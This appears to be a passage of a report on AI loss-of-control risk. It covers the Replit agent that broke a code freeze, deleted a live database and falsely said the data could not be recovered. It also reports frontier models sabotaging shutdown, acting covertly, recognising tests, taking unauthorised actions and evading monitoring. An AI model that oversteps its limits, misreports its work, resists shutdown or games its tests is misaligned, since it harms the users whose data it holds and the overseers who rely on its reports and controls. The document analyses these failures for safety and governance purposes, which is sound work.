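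Lemkin had ordered a code freeze on the project. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes the directive, "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". A file of standing instructions also required the agent to show him every proposed change before making it. On the ninth day he found that the agent had deleted the live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

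*Vibe coding service Replit deletes production database*, published by heise, describes screenshots in which the agent said that the database had appeared empty and that it had run a command called "db:push" without permission. Programmers commonly use a command of that name to make a database's structure match the code, which can delete whole tables.

The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the data, so nobody could recover it. He recovered it with Replit's rollback function, which returns a project to an earlier state, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). On 20 July he ordered another freeze, and the agent broke it within seconds.

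According to SaaStr's own account of the incident, the largest problem was that the version of the app Lemkin was experimenting with used the same database as the version meant for customers. Lemkin had not known this. Replit also gave him no way to enforce a freeze or to discuss plans with the agent without letting it change anything.

Lemkin published screenshots and posts, not a full log, so outsiders can't reconstruct the sequence of prompts. The agent's much-quoted statement that it "panicked" is weak evidence, since the agent produced it only after Lemkin asked for an explanation. An analyst can do without the statement, because the task is to explain how the deletion was possible, and the agent's motive is only part of that explanation.

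### Working through the method

An analyst using the public accounts might start with two losses: SaaStr permanently loses its customers' data, or the data is unusable for long enough to harm the business. Three hazards could lead to these losses: the agent can change live data without a person's approval, the operator is mistaken about the state of the data or the chances of recovering it, or no one has tested restoring the data from a backup.

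The control structure has three levels.

| Controller | What it acts on | Actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit's staff | The platform | Set the agent's permissions, build the rollback function, write the documentation | Users' complaints, the platform's records |
| Lemkin | The agent and the rollback function | Sets tasks, orders a freeze, approves changes, restores data | The agent's messages, the app on his screen |
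| The agent | The code and the database | Runs commands that read or change them | The results of those commands |

Drawing the diagram reveals two weaknesses before anyone considers how the agent might misbehave. Lemkin gave the freeze order to the agent, but nothing between the agent and the database enforced it. Much of what Lemkin knew about the database also came from the agent, which had been giving him false reports the day before.

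The third step takes one action by the agent and two by its human operator.

| Kind of unsafe action | Agent changes the database | Operator orders a freeze | Operator restores the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing to act | The agent leaves a change half finished, and the app misreads its records | The operator lets an agent that has filed false reports go on working with live data | The operator doesn't try, believing that recovery is impossible |
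| Acting when it is unsafe | The agent deletes live records | The operator relies on a freeze that nothing enforces | The operator overwrites sound new records with an old copy |
| Acting at the wrong time or out of order | The agent makes a change before the operator has approved it | The operator orders the freeze after a destructive command has started | The operator restores the data while the agent can still delete it again |
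| Stopping too soon or carrying on too long | The agent goes on to make further changes after the approved one | The operator lifts the freeze before checking what has changed | The operator interrupts the restore before it has finished |

Only a few of these things happened in July 2025. The others are equally possible with the same design, and a review of the incident alone would probably have missed them. The agent's false claim about recovery isn't in the table because a report is feedback, not a control action. The claim appears in the fourth step, as a reason for one of the operator's mistakes.

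In one causal scenario, the agent deletes live records during a freeze even though no component has broken and it doesn't intend to disobey. It queries the database and gets nothing back. This could mean that there are no records, that the query failed, or that the agent is looking in the wrong place, but the agent's process model becomes "the database is empty". If that were true, the command would do no harm. The agent's login lets it change the database, which is the live one. The freeze is one sentence among many in the agent's instructions, and by then the agent is giving more weight to the apparent fault.

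Another scenario explains how the operator could fail to restore the data. The agent has no access to Replit's documentation on rollback but still answers the operator's question confidently. The company's chief executive, Amjad Masad, gave this lack of access as the reason for the agent's error. The operator has just lost what the agent describes as months of work and has no separate display of the available backups. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that covered database changes, so the correct information existed but did not reach the operator. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that in hindsight he would have challenged the agent's claim. A less persistent user might have started rebuilding the database by hand.

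"The agent should be more careful with data" is no use as a requirement, since nobody could say whether a given agent met it. A tester could pass or fail these:

| Requirement | Test | It fails if |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's login cannot change the live database | Using that login, the tester tries to add, alter and delete a marked record | Any attempt succeeds |
| During a freeze, the platform refuses every change from the agent | The tester starts a freeze, tells the agent to edit a file and a record, then tries the same commands by hand | Any file or record is different afterwards |
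| A person must approve each deletion separately | The agent requests the deletion of 1,000 dummy records. The tester waits, approves it, and has the agent request another | Records disappear before the approval, or the second deletion goes ahead without its own |
| The operator can find and restore a backup without the agent | With the agent switched off, someone new to the product restores a dummy database | It takes more than 15 minutes, or any record is missing |

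The company would choose the fifteen minutes according to how long it can manage without its data.

All four requirements concern the agent's surroundings, so they are much easier to test than the agent's obedience. Under the 3/n rule, it takes about 3,000 runs with no violations to show that an agent breaks fewer than one freeze in a thousand. But a database that rejects a login today will reject it tomorrow unless somebody changes the settings, so a handful of attempts is usually enough.

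Replit's response covered part of this list. Within days Masad announced separate databases for development and live use, a simpler restore function, better access to documentation for the agent, and a planning-only mode. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that a planning mode would enforce a freeze. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent's sessions connect to the development database, while the published app uses a separate one.

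Even when the development and live databases are separate, the agent's work can reach the live data in two ways. First, a user can copy development data into the live database, which is appropriate only if the data is safe to use there, according to the same documentation. Lemkin's agent had filled a database with 4,000 fictional people, and a user in a hurry could copy such records across. Second, the agent writes the code that will run against the live data once the user publishes it. An analyst would add both routes to the control structure and repeat the steps.

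Some of these requirements could have been found without STPA. Professional programmers have long kept test and live databases apart, and readers of Tom's Hardware immediately asked why the agent had access to live data at all. An ordinary checklist would have caught that problem, but it would be less likely to cover an operator who gives up on a working backup because the agent has told him it doesn't exist. Anyone who analyses a known accident also already knows where to look, so a fairer test of STPA would be to use it on a system that hasn't failed yet.

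### What analysts have found in frontier AI

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies the method to a published argument that a company could safely use an AI agent for its own research. The analysis found causes involving people and organisations that the argument had not covered. In one scenario, staff detect an attempt to leak data but delay the shutdown because an important project is running, and the security team lacks the authority to overrule its managers. In another, the agent persuades a human auditor to approve its work. The argument was a sketch that was never meant to be complete, so finding gaps in it is a fairly easy test of the method.

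Something similar to the first scenario has since happened at OpenAI, where staff let testing continue after the alert that preceded the Hugging Face intrusion.

Barrett and colleagues contribute a set of prompts for the fourth step. They took the simplest control structure, in which people oversee one process that contains an AI, and asked how an AI could make each component fail. People may know they should switch a system off but be unwilling to because their business depends on it. They may overestimate or underestimate the AI's abilities. If the AI works much faster than its overseers, they have to act on predictions instead of feedback, and their predictions are likely to be poor. Barrett and colleagues therefore expect actions with the wrong timing or duration to be especially hard to prevent.

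Barrett and colleagues tested the prompts on an imaginary intelligence agency whose AI reads private chats and flags bomb plots. In one scenario, the agency orders the AI to flag every message containing a certain word. The AI finds that this would give the human analysts too many false alarms, and ignores the order. Its overseers notice the missing flags and force it to comply, which makes the analysts more likely to miss a real plot. Someone analyzing the scenario who assumed that disobedience is always the fault to correct would have missed this risk. But the case is invented, and Barrett and colleagues did not compare their prompts with any other method.

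The most detailed application is *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026). It applies STPA and two related methods to a model of a typical AI company that uses a coding agent internally, with safeguards pieced together from what companies have published.

A study using STPA found that an order to stop the agent can be correct and still come too late, because an alert waits in a queue or several people have to agree. The study identifies a 30-minute monitoring delay in its model as a concern. An agent that acts every ten seconds would take 180 actions in that time.

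The second method was to read the published safety policies as if they were an early design and check whether every task had an owner. This turned up about 50 gaps. No policy named who could pause or restrict an agent, or who kept the rules behind the access controls up to date. The policies gave one role the authority to widen an agent's deployment but gave no role the authority to narrow it. Companies may well have assigned these tasks without saying so publicly, but outsiders can't check whether they have.

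The third method is to look for danger in ordinary variation, when nothing has failed. Over some months, staff grant exceptions to permissions, delete alarms that never go off, and approve more code per reviewer. Each decision is sensible, but together they weaken all the safeguards at once, so a problem that gets past one is likely to get past the rest. A new model can also suddenly make the monitoring out of date. Reviewers who read the agent's explanation before its code tend to check that the two match, and ask less often whether the code should exist.

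Tests of a model in isolation would reveal none of this. However, Carlucci and colleagues worked from documents about how companies are supposed to operate, so they can't tell whether the drift is happening. They also decline to rank their findings, because estimating likelihoods would require incident records that only the companies have. This limits the method's practical use, since a safety team with fifty gaps and money to close ten needs another way to set priorities, such as the size of the loss each gap could lead to.

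Another common objection is cost. Mylius responds by citing a trial at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months, which is cheap for a large company. They found design flaws that, if fixed early, would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. However, this judgement was made in hindsight, and one of the two people who reported it, Thomas, helped to write the handbook.

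### Thinking up the chain

Sourbut, who modelled loss-of-control risks at the UK's AI Security Institute in 2024, thinks analysts should look beyond the company. Above the agent and its monitoring are the managers who set priorities, then regulators and courts, then the public debate through which a society works out what is happening to it. At every level, an analyst can check sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. A regulator, for example, may receive excellent reports but have too few staff to understand them. In Lemkin's case, Replit's management responded to angry posts on X, a channel that works poorly for customers without a large following.

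Sourbut's main addition to Leveson is that an AI system, unlike ordinary machinery, can act on the levels of control above it. It could falsify the logs its company relies on, or help somebody lobby against a law. Even an obedient system can weaken oversight by replacing researchers, because that leaves a laboratory with fewer potential whistleblowers. Weakening one level makes the next easier to weaken, so Sourbut describes loss of control more often as a vicious cycle than as a single moment. Leveson had already warned that safety standards can take years to change, which gives such a cycle time to continue.

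The essay gives no rule for where to stop tracing causes. Sourbut admits that choosing which systems to examine is an art, and an analyst who follows every causal chain upwards will end up trying to map all of society. A practical limit is to stop at the most senior person who could have changed the outcome and might read the analysis. For the deleted database, that person is Replit's chief executive.

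### Gaps that analysts leave and agents find

The four kinds of unsafe action help analysts examine an action thoroughly, but only if it is already on their list. The Hugging Face intrusion began when agents left each other messages on the server that supplied their software, and few analysts would have listed that action. They could have anticipated the general idea, though. Mylius's analysis, from a year earlier, includes an agent that stores notes in ordinary files to get around the wiping of its memory.

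Different analysts also produce different lists, as Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge. A company can use these differences to estimate how many scenarios have been missed, by having two teams work separately. Suppose one team finds 40 scenarios and the other finds 30, with 20 in common. The second team has found half of the first team's scenarios. If it has also found half of all possible scenarios, the total is about 60. The teams have found 50 between them, so both have missed about ten. The number missed is probably higher, because people with the same training tend to overlook the same things.

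Intent is hard to write down completely. An instruction to change nothing would also have forbidden the restore that saved Lemkin's data. If the rule were instead that the customer table must never be empty, an agent could satisfy it by filling the table with 4,000 fictional people. Analysts can reduce the problem by limiting what the agent can reach, since nobody has to specify exactly how to treat a database that the agent can't touch.

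An agent that defects makes each gap more dangerous. Suppose a company's safeguards block 95% of the routes to some harm. An agent that stumbles into one route at random gets through one time in twenty. If it keeps trying routes at random, its chance of getting through within twenty attempts is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%, and an agent that chooses its routes well will need fewer attempts. Carlucci and colleagues warn that their third method assumes people and machines are doing their best, and doesn't apply to an agent that adapts to escape monitoring. Barrett and colleagues exclude deliberate subversion by outsiders and collusion between agents from their study.

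The usual reply is to treat the agent as a security problem. In 2014 William Young and Leveson described a security version of the method, STPA-Sec, in which analysts start from the losses they can't accept instead of from a list of possible attackers. The steps are much the same, but in the fourth the analyst also asks how someone could cause each unsafe action on purpose. This changes the second scenario for Lemkin's agent. If the agent might lie about backups, giving it better documentation won't help, and the only remedy is a display that it can't alter. The security approach also changes how we see the random search in the example. The agent would fail 19 times on average before it succeeded, and each failure is a chance to catch it if someone reads the record of refused commands.

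Carlucci and colleagues used language models to suggest scenarios for the list, and Mylius expects such help to make the method practical on a large scale. For security, though, a company that suspects a model of defecting should not rely on that model to find gaps in the controls on it.

Requirements on an agent's surroundings are the most robust, because they work the same way whether the agent is confused, reckless or hostile. But the surroundings can also have faults, as OpenAI's sandboxes and the test machines of Anthropic's partner did. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether any control structure would work for an AI system far more capable than its overseers. They think the analysis would be useful even if none did, because failing to find an adequate structure would give designers a reason not to build the system.

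## Setting limits, warning signs and responses

Before an agent starts work, a tester can check that its login doesn't allow it to change a live database. Once the agent is working, somebody also has to notice when it is nearing a limit and know how to respond. A rule for this needs a limit on what the agent may do, a sign that the limit is near, and a response decided in advance.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described measures of this kind in November 2026. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI trains its most advanced models without an internet connection. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the work stops automatically. For research jobs, OpenAI can also halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The warning sign is the weak point, because a model that has reached the internet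 has already crossed the limit. Repeated blocked attempts to connect would be an earlier sign.

The company with the coding agent could write its rules like this:

| Limit | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The agent may spend $500 a day | It has spent $300 | The platform blocks further spending until an engineer has looked at the job |
| The agent may use only the permissions on its list | The system refuses three of its requests in an hour | The platform suspends its login, and a safety officer reads the log before restoring it |
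| Every process stops within five minutes of an order | A weekly drill takes more than three minutes | The agent gets no long jobs until a drill takes less than three |

The sign has to come early enough for the response to work. A driver at 30 mph who takes a second and a half to react travels about 20 metres before the brakes come on. For an agent, the equivalent is:

warning point = limit − (rate × response time)

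If the agent can spend $10 a minute and an engineer takes 20 minutes to respond, the agent can spend another $200 after a warning, so the warning has to come at $300 to keep the total within $500. An automatic block that works in 35 seconds could wait until about $494 and would interrupt far fewer ordinary jobs.

### Apollo's three levers

Stix and colleagues propose limiting where a company deploys an AI system, what the system can affect, and what it has permission to do. They don't propose limits on the system's abilities, because researchers disagree about which abilities could lead to a loss of control and how much of each would be dangerous. A company can set the proposed limits without settling either question.

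The first lever, deployment context, combines a setting with a task. An AI system that transcribes old documents for an army carries much less risk than one that helps choose targets, though both are in a military setting. Stix and colleagues regard critical infrastructure, military operations and AI research as likely high-stakes settings. A malfunction there would do more damage and could spread before anyone had time to react, though it isn't necessarily more likely. Stix and colleagues would rule out some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

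The second lever is a system's affordances, meaning the resources and opportunities it has for affecting the world. A system with no email connection can't email anyone, however persuasively it writes. A system that can open cloud computing accounts may be able to give itself more computing power. For each affordance, a company should ask whether the task requires it and what else it would make possible.

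Permissions, the third lever, determine what the system may do with its affordances. A system might have access to a social media site and be allowed to read posts but not publish them. Stix and colleagues recommend the security principle of least privilege, which means granting only the permissions a task needs.

AI agents can take unauthorised actions when they have more access than their task requires. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, reports that the UK AI Security Institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet without escaping from the test environment.

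### What one permission costs

Suppose the company has to decide whether its coding agent may change live customer records without approval. All the figures are invented. The agent proposes 200 changes a day, of which 190 add records and 10 alter or delete existing ones. One change in 10,000 is seriously wrong. A wrong addition costs $500 to fix, and a wrong deletion costs $200,000. Reviewing a change takes an engineer three minutes, costs $5 and catches 80% of the mistakes.

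| Permission | Cost of reviews per day | Expected loss per day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent makes every change alone | $0 | $210 | $210 |
| An engineer approves alterations and deletions | $50 | $50 | $100 |
| An engineer approves everything | $1,000 | $42 | $1,042 |

The middle option is the least burdensome, but it makes the agent less useful. A job that needs a deletion at two in the morning has to wait until an engineer arrives. Removing access to live data altogether would create far more work. If an engineer needs 15 minutes to make each change by hand, 200 changes a day would take 50 hours.

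The company could drop the reviews if the agent got fewer than about one deletion in 32,000 wrong, because they would then cost more than they save. By the 3/n rule, showing this would take 96,000 deletions without a mistake, or about 26 years at ten a day. When mistakes are rare and expensive, a company is unlikely to learn from experience alone that it can safely remove a limit.

Monitoring an agent is an alternative to restricting it, but it also has a downside. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

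Stix and colleagues expect drawbacks like these to weaken limits over time. As AI systems become more useful, companies and governments will want to give them more access, and more capable systems may persuade people to grant it. Society would then reach what they call a "state of vulnerability", in which a single malfunction could cause a loss of control. The researchers compare each later deployment to a roll of the dice and think most paths eventually end badly.

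That conclusion depends on the risk not falling. A steady 1% risk each year adds up to about 39% over 50 years and approaches certainty over longer periods. But if the risk starts at 1% and halves every year, the total never reaches 2%. Stix and colleagues similarly say that layers of safeguards might hold off a loss of control indefinitely.

### Seven indicators

A company also needs to know which signs to look for. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, adapts a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. It lists seven indicators, which are types of behaviour that could signal a loss of control. An indication is a documented case of one. The last column of the table suggests how a company might check for each indicator.

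| Indicator | Meaning | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Covertly pursuing goals its operator doesn't share while appearing to cooperate | Compare its conduct in tests and in ordinary use |
| Manipulation | Exploiting vulnerable people, or working with other AI systems to get round human control | Have specialists read a sample of conversations |
| Deception | Systematically creating false beliefs in people | Compare its reports with the logs |
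| Self-preserving behaviour | Acting to avoid shutdown, correction or replacement | Order a shutdown and record what it does |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtaining access, data or help beyond its authority | Count its uses of credentials nobody gave it |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursuing a goal that matched the intended one only in training | Test it in unfamiliar situations |
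| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually becoming less aligned over successive deployments | Repeat the same tests after every update |

Some warning signs are easy to count. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research in which o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials. Clearer instructions that shutdown took priority reduced sabotage in some models but didn't eliminate it. People can still dispute what this count means, because a model that obeys once its instructions are clearer may have been confused about its priorities. Scheming is even harder to establish, because someone has to decide what the system was trying to achieve.

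The categories are also very broad. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues treat insecure code as a case of goal misgeneralisation, and cite a study that found vulnerabilities in about 12% of AI-written files. Human programmers write insecure code too, so these vulnerabilities are weak evidence of a loss of control.

### Warning levels

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues combine the indicators into a scale from 0 to 5, modelled partly on Britain's terrorism threat levels.

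| Level | What people have observed |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications anywhere |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings on the same indicator |
| 3, high | A consistent pattern across several real deployments, or two indicators together in one system |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm |
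| 5, emergency | Controls have failed, corrections don't work, and people are suffering harm on a large scale |

They take no position on the current level, and the Hugging Face intrusion shows how hard it would be to choose one. OpenAI's agents took credentials, experimented with false records and harmed another company, which suggests level 4, but they did so during a controlled test, which suggests level 1. The scale has no level for a controlled test that causes harm in the outside world.

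It is also unclear whether a severe case must meet every item in the description of level 4 or only some of them. In *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) matched five of the seven indicators to behaviour that Anthropic had reported in a single model. Nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions, and Anthropic considered the final model its best aligned so far. If three indicators were enough for level 4, that model might qualify.

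The scale also doesn't specify what anyone should do at each level, so a government could announce a move from level 2 to level 3 without any company having to change anything. To turn the scale into rules, someone would have to attach a response to each level, such as a ban on new permissions at level 3.

### The companies' thresholds

AI companies publish their own thresholds, which usually describe what a model can do and sometimes how people use it. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and two of its thresholds relate to loss of control. The first covers AI systems that have extensive access to sensitive assets and could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe irreversibly more likely. Deciding whether a system has reached this threshold is almost entirely a matter of judgement, because people have to decide what counts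 as "extensive" access and a "moderate" capacity for subterfuge.

The second threshold covers automated AI research. A model reaches it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. Anthropic would also count the threshold as met if the pace of AI progress doubled, plausibly because of automation. If models normally become 9 times as good in a year, by a measure that combines computing power and efficiency, they would have to make two years' progress in one and become 81 (9 × 9) times as good. Staff can estimate the pace, but they must judge how much of the increase came from automation.

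OpenAI's main rules are in its *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, which promises measurable thresholds. It tracks AI self-improvement partly because this could make AI harder to control. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an online critique, argues that the highest threshold, "Critical", comes too late. One test for "Critical" is that progress between generations of models is five times as fast as before for several months. If "several" means seven, the company would have made 35 months of progress at the earlier pace before the test was met.

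The critique also objects that OpenAI doesn't define what counts as a generation's improvement and lets no outsider check the result. It proposes halting when a model can succeed half the time at tasks that would take a person two months. This limit is easier to check in principle, but someone would have to build and time enough two-month tasks, and success on them wouldn't directly show how fast research was speeding up.

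OpenAI's 2025 framework set no thresholds for several of the behaviours closest to loss of control. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI put autonomous replication, deliberate underperformance in tests and the bypassing of safeguards into a separate group for further research. OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet specific regulatory obligations, does include risk tiers for loss of control.

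Tkeshelashvili and colleagues note that Google DeepMind updated its framework in September 2025 to cover misaligned models that might interfere with operators' ability to direct, modify or shut them down. Stix and colleagues quote another of the company's 2025 thresholds, which a model reaches once people have used it to accelerate AI progress "substantially" beyond historical rates. Although the historical rate is a number, deciding whether progress has "substantially" exceeded it takes judgement. Like OpenAI's test, this threshold can be met only after the acceleration has happened.

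### What happened when a model reached a threshold

Even a threshold that relies heavily on test results can take weeks to apply. After the Hugging Face intrusion in July 2026, several experts argued in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) that OpenAI's models appeared to have reached the "Critical" level of risk. OpenAI had promised to pause development at that level until it had better controls. It later announced, based on test results and expert opinion, that it could not rule out critical cyber abilities in a model called Astra. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the threshold and needed stronger safeguards.

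Meanwhile, OpenAI had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, and tightened permissions across its research systems. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) also reports that the company was rewriting its framework. The experts understood OpenAI to have promised more than pausing one run. "Cannot rule out" is still a sensible standard for a warning sign, because a company that waits for proof will respond late.

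Both companies now rely more on written arguments. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced run of reinforcement learning. Anthropic's policy calls for a "strong argument" that a model is safe. An argument can address dangers that companies didn't anticipate when they set thresholds, but Anthropic acknowledges that companies may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

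Anthropic also treats its strictest measures as recommendations for the whole industry, and doesn't promise to follow them if other companies don't. It reasons that if careful companies paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. It does promise to follow the recommendations in some cases where it is confident that its competitors are doing the same. Like Singh's officers, each of whom acts only if the others will, AI companies could all wait for that assurance, and then none would pause.

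### Why a passed test may prove little

Thresholds and safety arguments both depend on tests, and some models can detect when they are being tested. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model would work against it. Its tests catch 95% of such models, and a sound model always passes. Of 1,000 new models, 900 would be sound and pass, and 5 of the 100 unsound ones would also pass. A model that passes therefore has a 5 in 905 chance of being unsound, or about 0.6%.

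If half of the unsound models recognised the tests and behaved well throughout, about 52 of the 100 unsound models would pass. The chance that a model that passed was unsound would then rise to 5.5%, roughly ten times the earlier figure. If every unsound model recognised the tests, the company would learn nothing from a pass, and the chance would still be 10%.

Anthropic reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests, according to Verma and Tkeshelashvili. A model can suspect a test without changing its behaviour, so this doesn't mean that 29% of the results were false. If the company had 3,000 runs without a failure and discarded 29% of them, 2,130 would remain, and the upper bound on the failure rate would rise only from 1 to 1.4 per thousand.

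More seriously, the suspicion was concentrated in the scenarios that matter most for loss of control, such as resistance to shutdown. A company may therefore have thousands of useful results about ordinary work but very few about shutdown. It should calculate a separate bound for each kind of scenario, because an overall figure would hide the shortage of shutdown results.

The problem remained in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026). Anthropic's list of limitations in its own safety argument includes that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that misalignment may appear only in certain contexts and be harder to find than expected.

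### Failures that need an opportunity

Some failures may be too rare to appear in a trial, even if the model doesn't know it is being watched. Suppose one task in 2,000 gives the coding agent an opportunity to remove a restriction on itself, and it would take 5% of those opportunities. It would then remove a restriction once in 40,000 tasks on average. In a trial of 3,000 tasks, the company would have only about a 7% chance of seeing this. Once customers were setting 50,000 tasks a day, it would happen more than once a day on average.

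Testers can get round this by creating the opportunity, as Verma and Tkeshelashvili describe the UK AI Security Institute doing with Mythos Preview. The institute found no sabotage when it gave the model ordinary research tasks. In other tests, it placed the model partway through a task in which the earlier steps already led towards sabotage. The model continued the sabotage at twice the rate of its predecessors, usually covertly. These tests show what the model might do if a mistake or someone else's instructions brought it to such a point, but not how often it would get there by itself.

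The length and variety of real work matter too. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before using the model more widely inside the company, but the most worrying behaviour appeared only during the monitored use that followed. Verma and Tkeshelashvili conclude that control should depend less on tests before release and more on gradual deployment, live monitoring and repeated decisions about whether to continue. A company following this approach would widen an agent's permissions in stages and record how many real opportunities to misbehave the agent had at each stage.

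### When an incident becomes an emergency

Somani and colleagues found in 2025 that there was no clear threshold for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. Companies' published safety frameworks had no common approach to escalation, which means passing a problem to people with more authority. Somani and colleagues recommend that developers write escalation procedures, practise them regularly, and prepare fast, flexible containment measures.

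The missing threshold could use facts that staff can establish within minutes. A company might ask whether the system is active on computers outside its authority, and whether an order to stop it has failed. Staff could be required to wake the head of security if either answer is yes, and to call the government within the hour if both are. The rule would cause some false alarms, but an unnecessary call does little harm compared with a day's delay.

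So far, companies have mostly decided for themselves when to stop, and a company that pauses voluntarily can resume when it likes. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 so that safety and security measures could keep up with development.

### Reporting and audit duties

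New York, California and Illinois have begun to set duties for AI companies that don't depend on a company's own policy. *New York RAISE Act*, published by The Paypers in November 2026, describes the New York and California rules. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, published by the law firm Morrison Foerster in July, describes the Illinois audits.

| State and law | Duty | Deadline | Applies from |
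|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Report critical safety incidents | 15 days | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Report critical safety incidents | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Undergo an independent audit | Every year | 2028 |

New York's duty applies to developers of large advanced models with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, less than 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue, so publicity may be a stronger deterrent than the fine.

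The reports will help regulators learn from incidents, but most will come too late to help contain one. Their usefulness also depends on what counts as an incident. California's wording on loss of control requires death or injury, so the Hugging Face intrusion probably wouldn't have qualified under it. Companies also can't report incidents they haven't noticed. Anthropic took from January to August 2026 to find an intrusion by one of its own models, and neither reporting deadline would have made it look sooner.

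Audits could help because they can check the rules before anything goes wrong. An auditor could order a surprise drill, time how long an agent takes to stop, and ask who has the authority to suspend it on a weekend. But a yearly audit can miss a lot when a company changes its models every few months. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes a law that would add embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's. His proposal also includes speed limits to prevent AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement.

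### Containment and control

After the incidents of summer 2026, AI companies moved quickly to restrict their systems. In December, Verma argued that containing AI agents in this way is not the same as controlling them, and that people can't do either unless they can see the agents.

If the government locks the rebel brigade in its barracks, it has contained the brigade but still can't send it to defend the border. Likewise, a company that seals an agent in a sandbox limits the harm without gaining control of the agent. To get any benefit from the agent, the company has to let something out, such as the code the agent writes, and that code may do harm when someone runs it.

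Containment is still valuable, but it depends on detection just as much as control does. OpenAI can now halt a research model's output 35 seconds after an order, but in July its agents were active outside their limits for 12 days before anyone ordered a halt. A faster halt would barely shorten a delay like that.

Companies should therefore test their monitoring as regularly as they test their agents. Staff could stage 50 harmless breaches a month, without telling the people on duty, and record how many the monitoring catches and how quickly. If it catches 25, the company should assume the monitoring misses about half of real breaches of the same kind, and set the agent's permissions accordingly.

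## Using liability and insurance to prevent control failures

Limiting and monitoring its AI agents costs a company money, but much of the benefit goes to strangers whose systems the agents would otherwise damage. Liability for that damage gives the company a reason to prevent it. Hanson relies on liability to protect bystanders from runaway machines, and he thinks bystanders need not worry much about these machines if those responsible can pay.

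### How liability rewards care

Suppose a company's coding agent has a 2% chance each year of breaking into a stranger's systems and doing $10 million of damage, an expected harm of $200,000 a year. A barrier that costs $50,000 a year would halve the risk. If the company has to pay for all the damage, the barrier saves it $100,000 a year on average and is worth buying, but if it never has to pay, buying the barrier only loses it money. Liability can therefore give the company a reason to buy the barrier without a regulator having to know that the barrier exists.

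Drivers usually pay for harm they cause only if they were negligent, meaning that they took less than reasonable care. Under strict liability, people pay however careful they were. Courts apply it to uncommon activities that can create large risks even when people are careful. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the examples of dynamite and pet tigers, and thinks the most advanced AI should be treated similarly. Strict liability would spare courts from deciding what a careful AI company would have done, and would give the company a reason to look for precautions that nobody has tried yet.

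The liability standard for AI agents is unclear. Strict liability usually applies to defective products and negligence to poor services, but software has features of both a product and a service, as Gabison and Xian (2025) explain in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*.

Under either standard, victims have to notice the harm and trace it to someone. At least two of the companies that Anthropic's models broke into had not noticed. If victims recover damages for only one failure in four, the company in the example expects to pay $50,000 a year instead of $200,000. The barrier then saves the company only $25,000, so the company has no financial reason to buy it. Courts could restore the incentive by awarding four times the harm in the cases they hear.

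### How an insurer prices a driver

Insurers use data on past crashes to set the premiums that drivers pay in advance. Suppose 100,000 similar drivers make 5,000 claims a year, averaging $6,000 each. The insurer needs $300 a year from each driver to cover the claims, plus its own costs. If drivers who have crashed before make claims at twice the average rate, it needs $600 from each of them to cover their claims. It can also offer a discount to drivers who install a device that records speeding.

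Insurance can weaken a driver's incentive to take care, because the insurer pays for the crash. This is one reason policies have a deductible, the first part of each loss, which the driver still pays.

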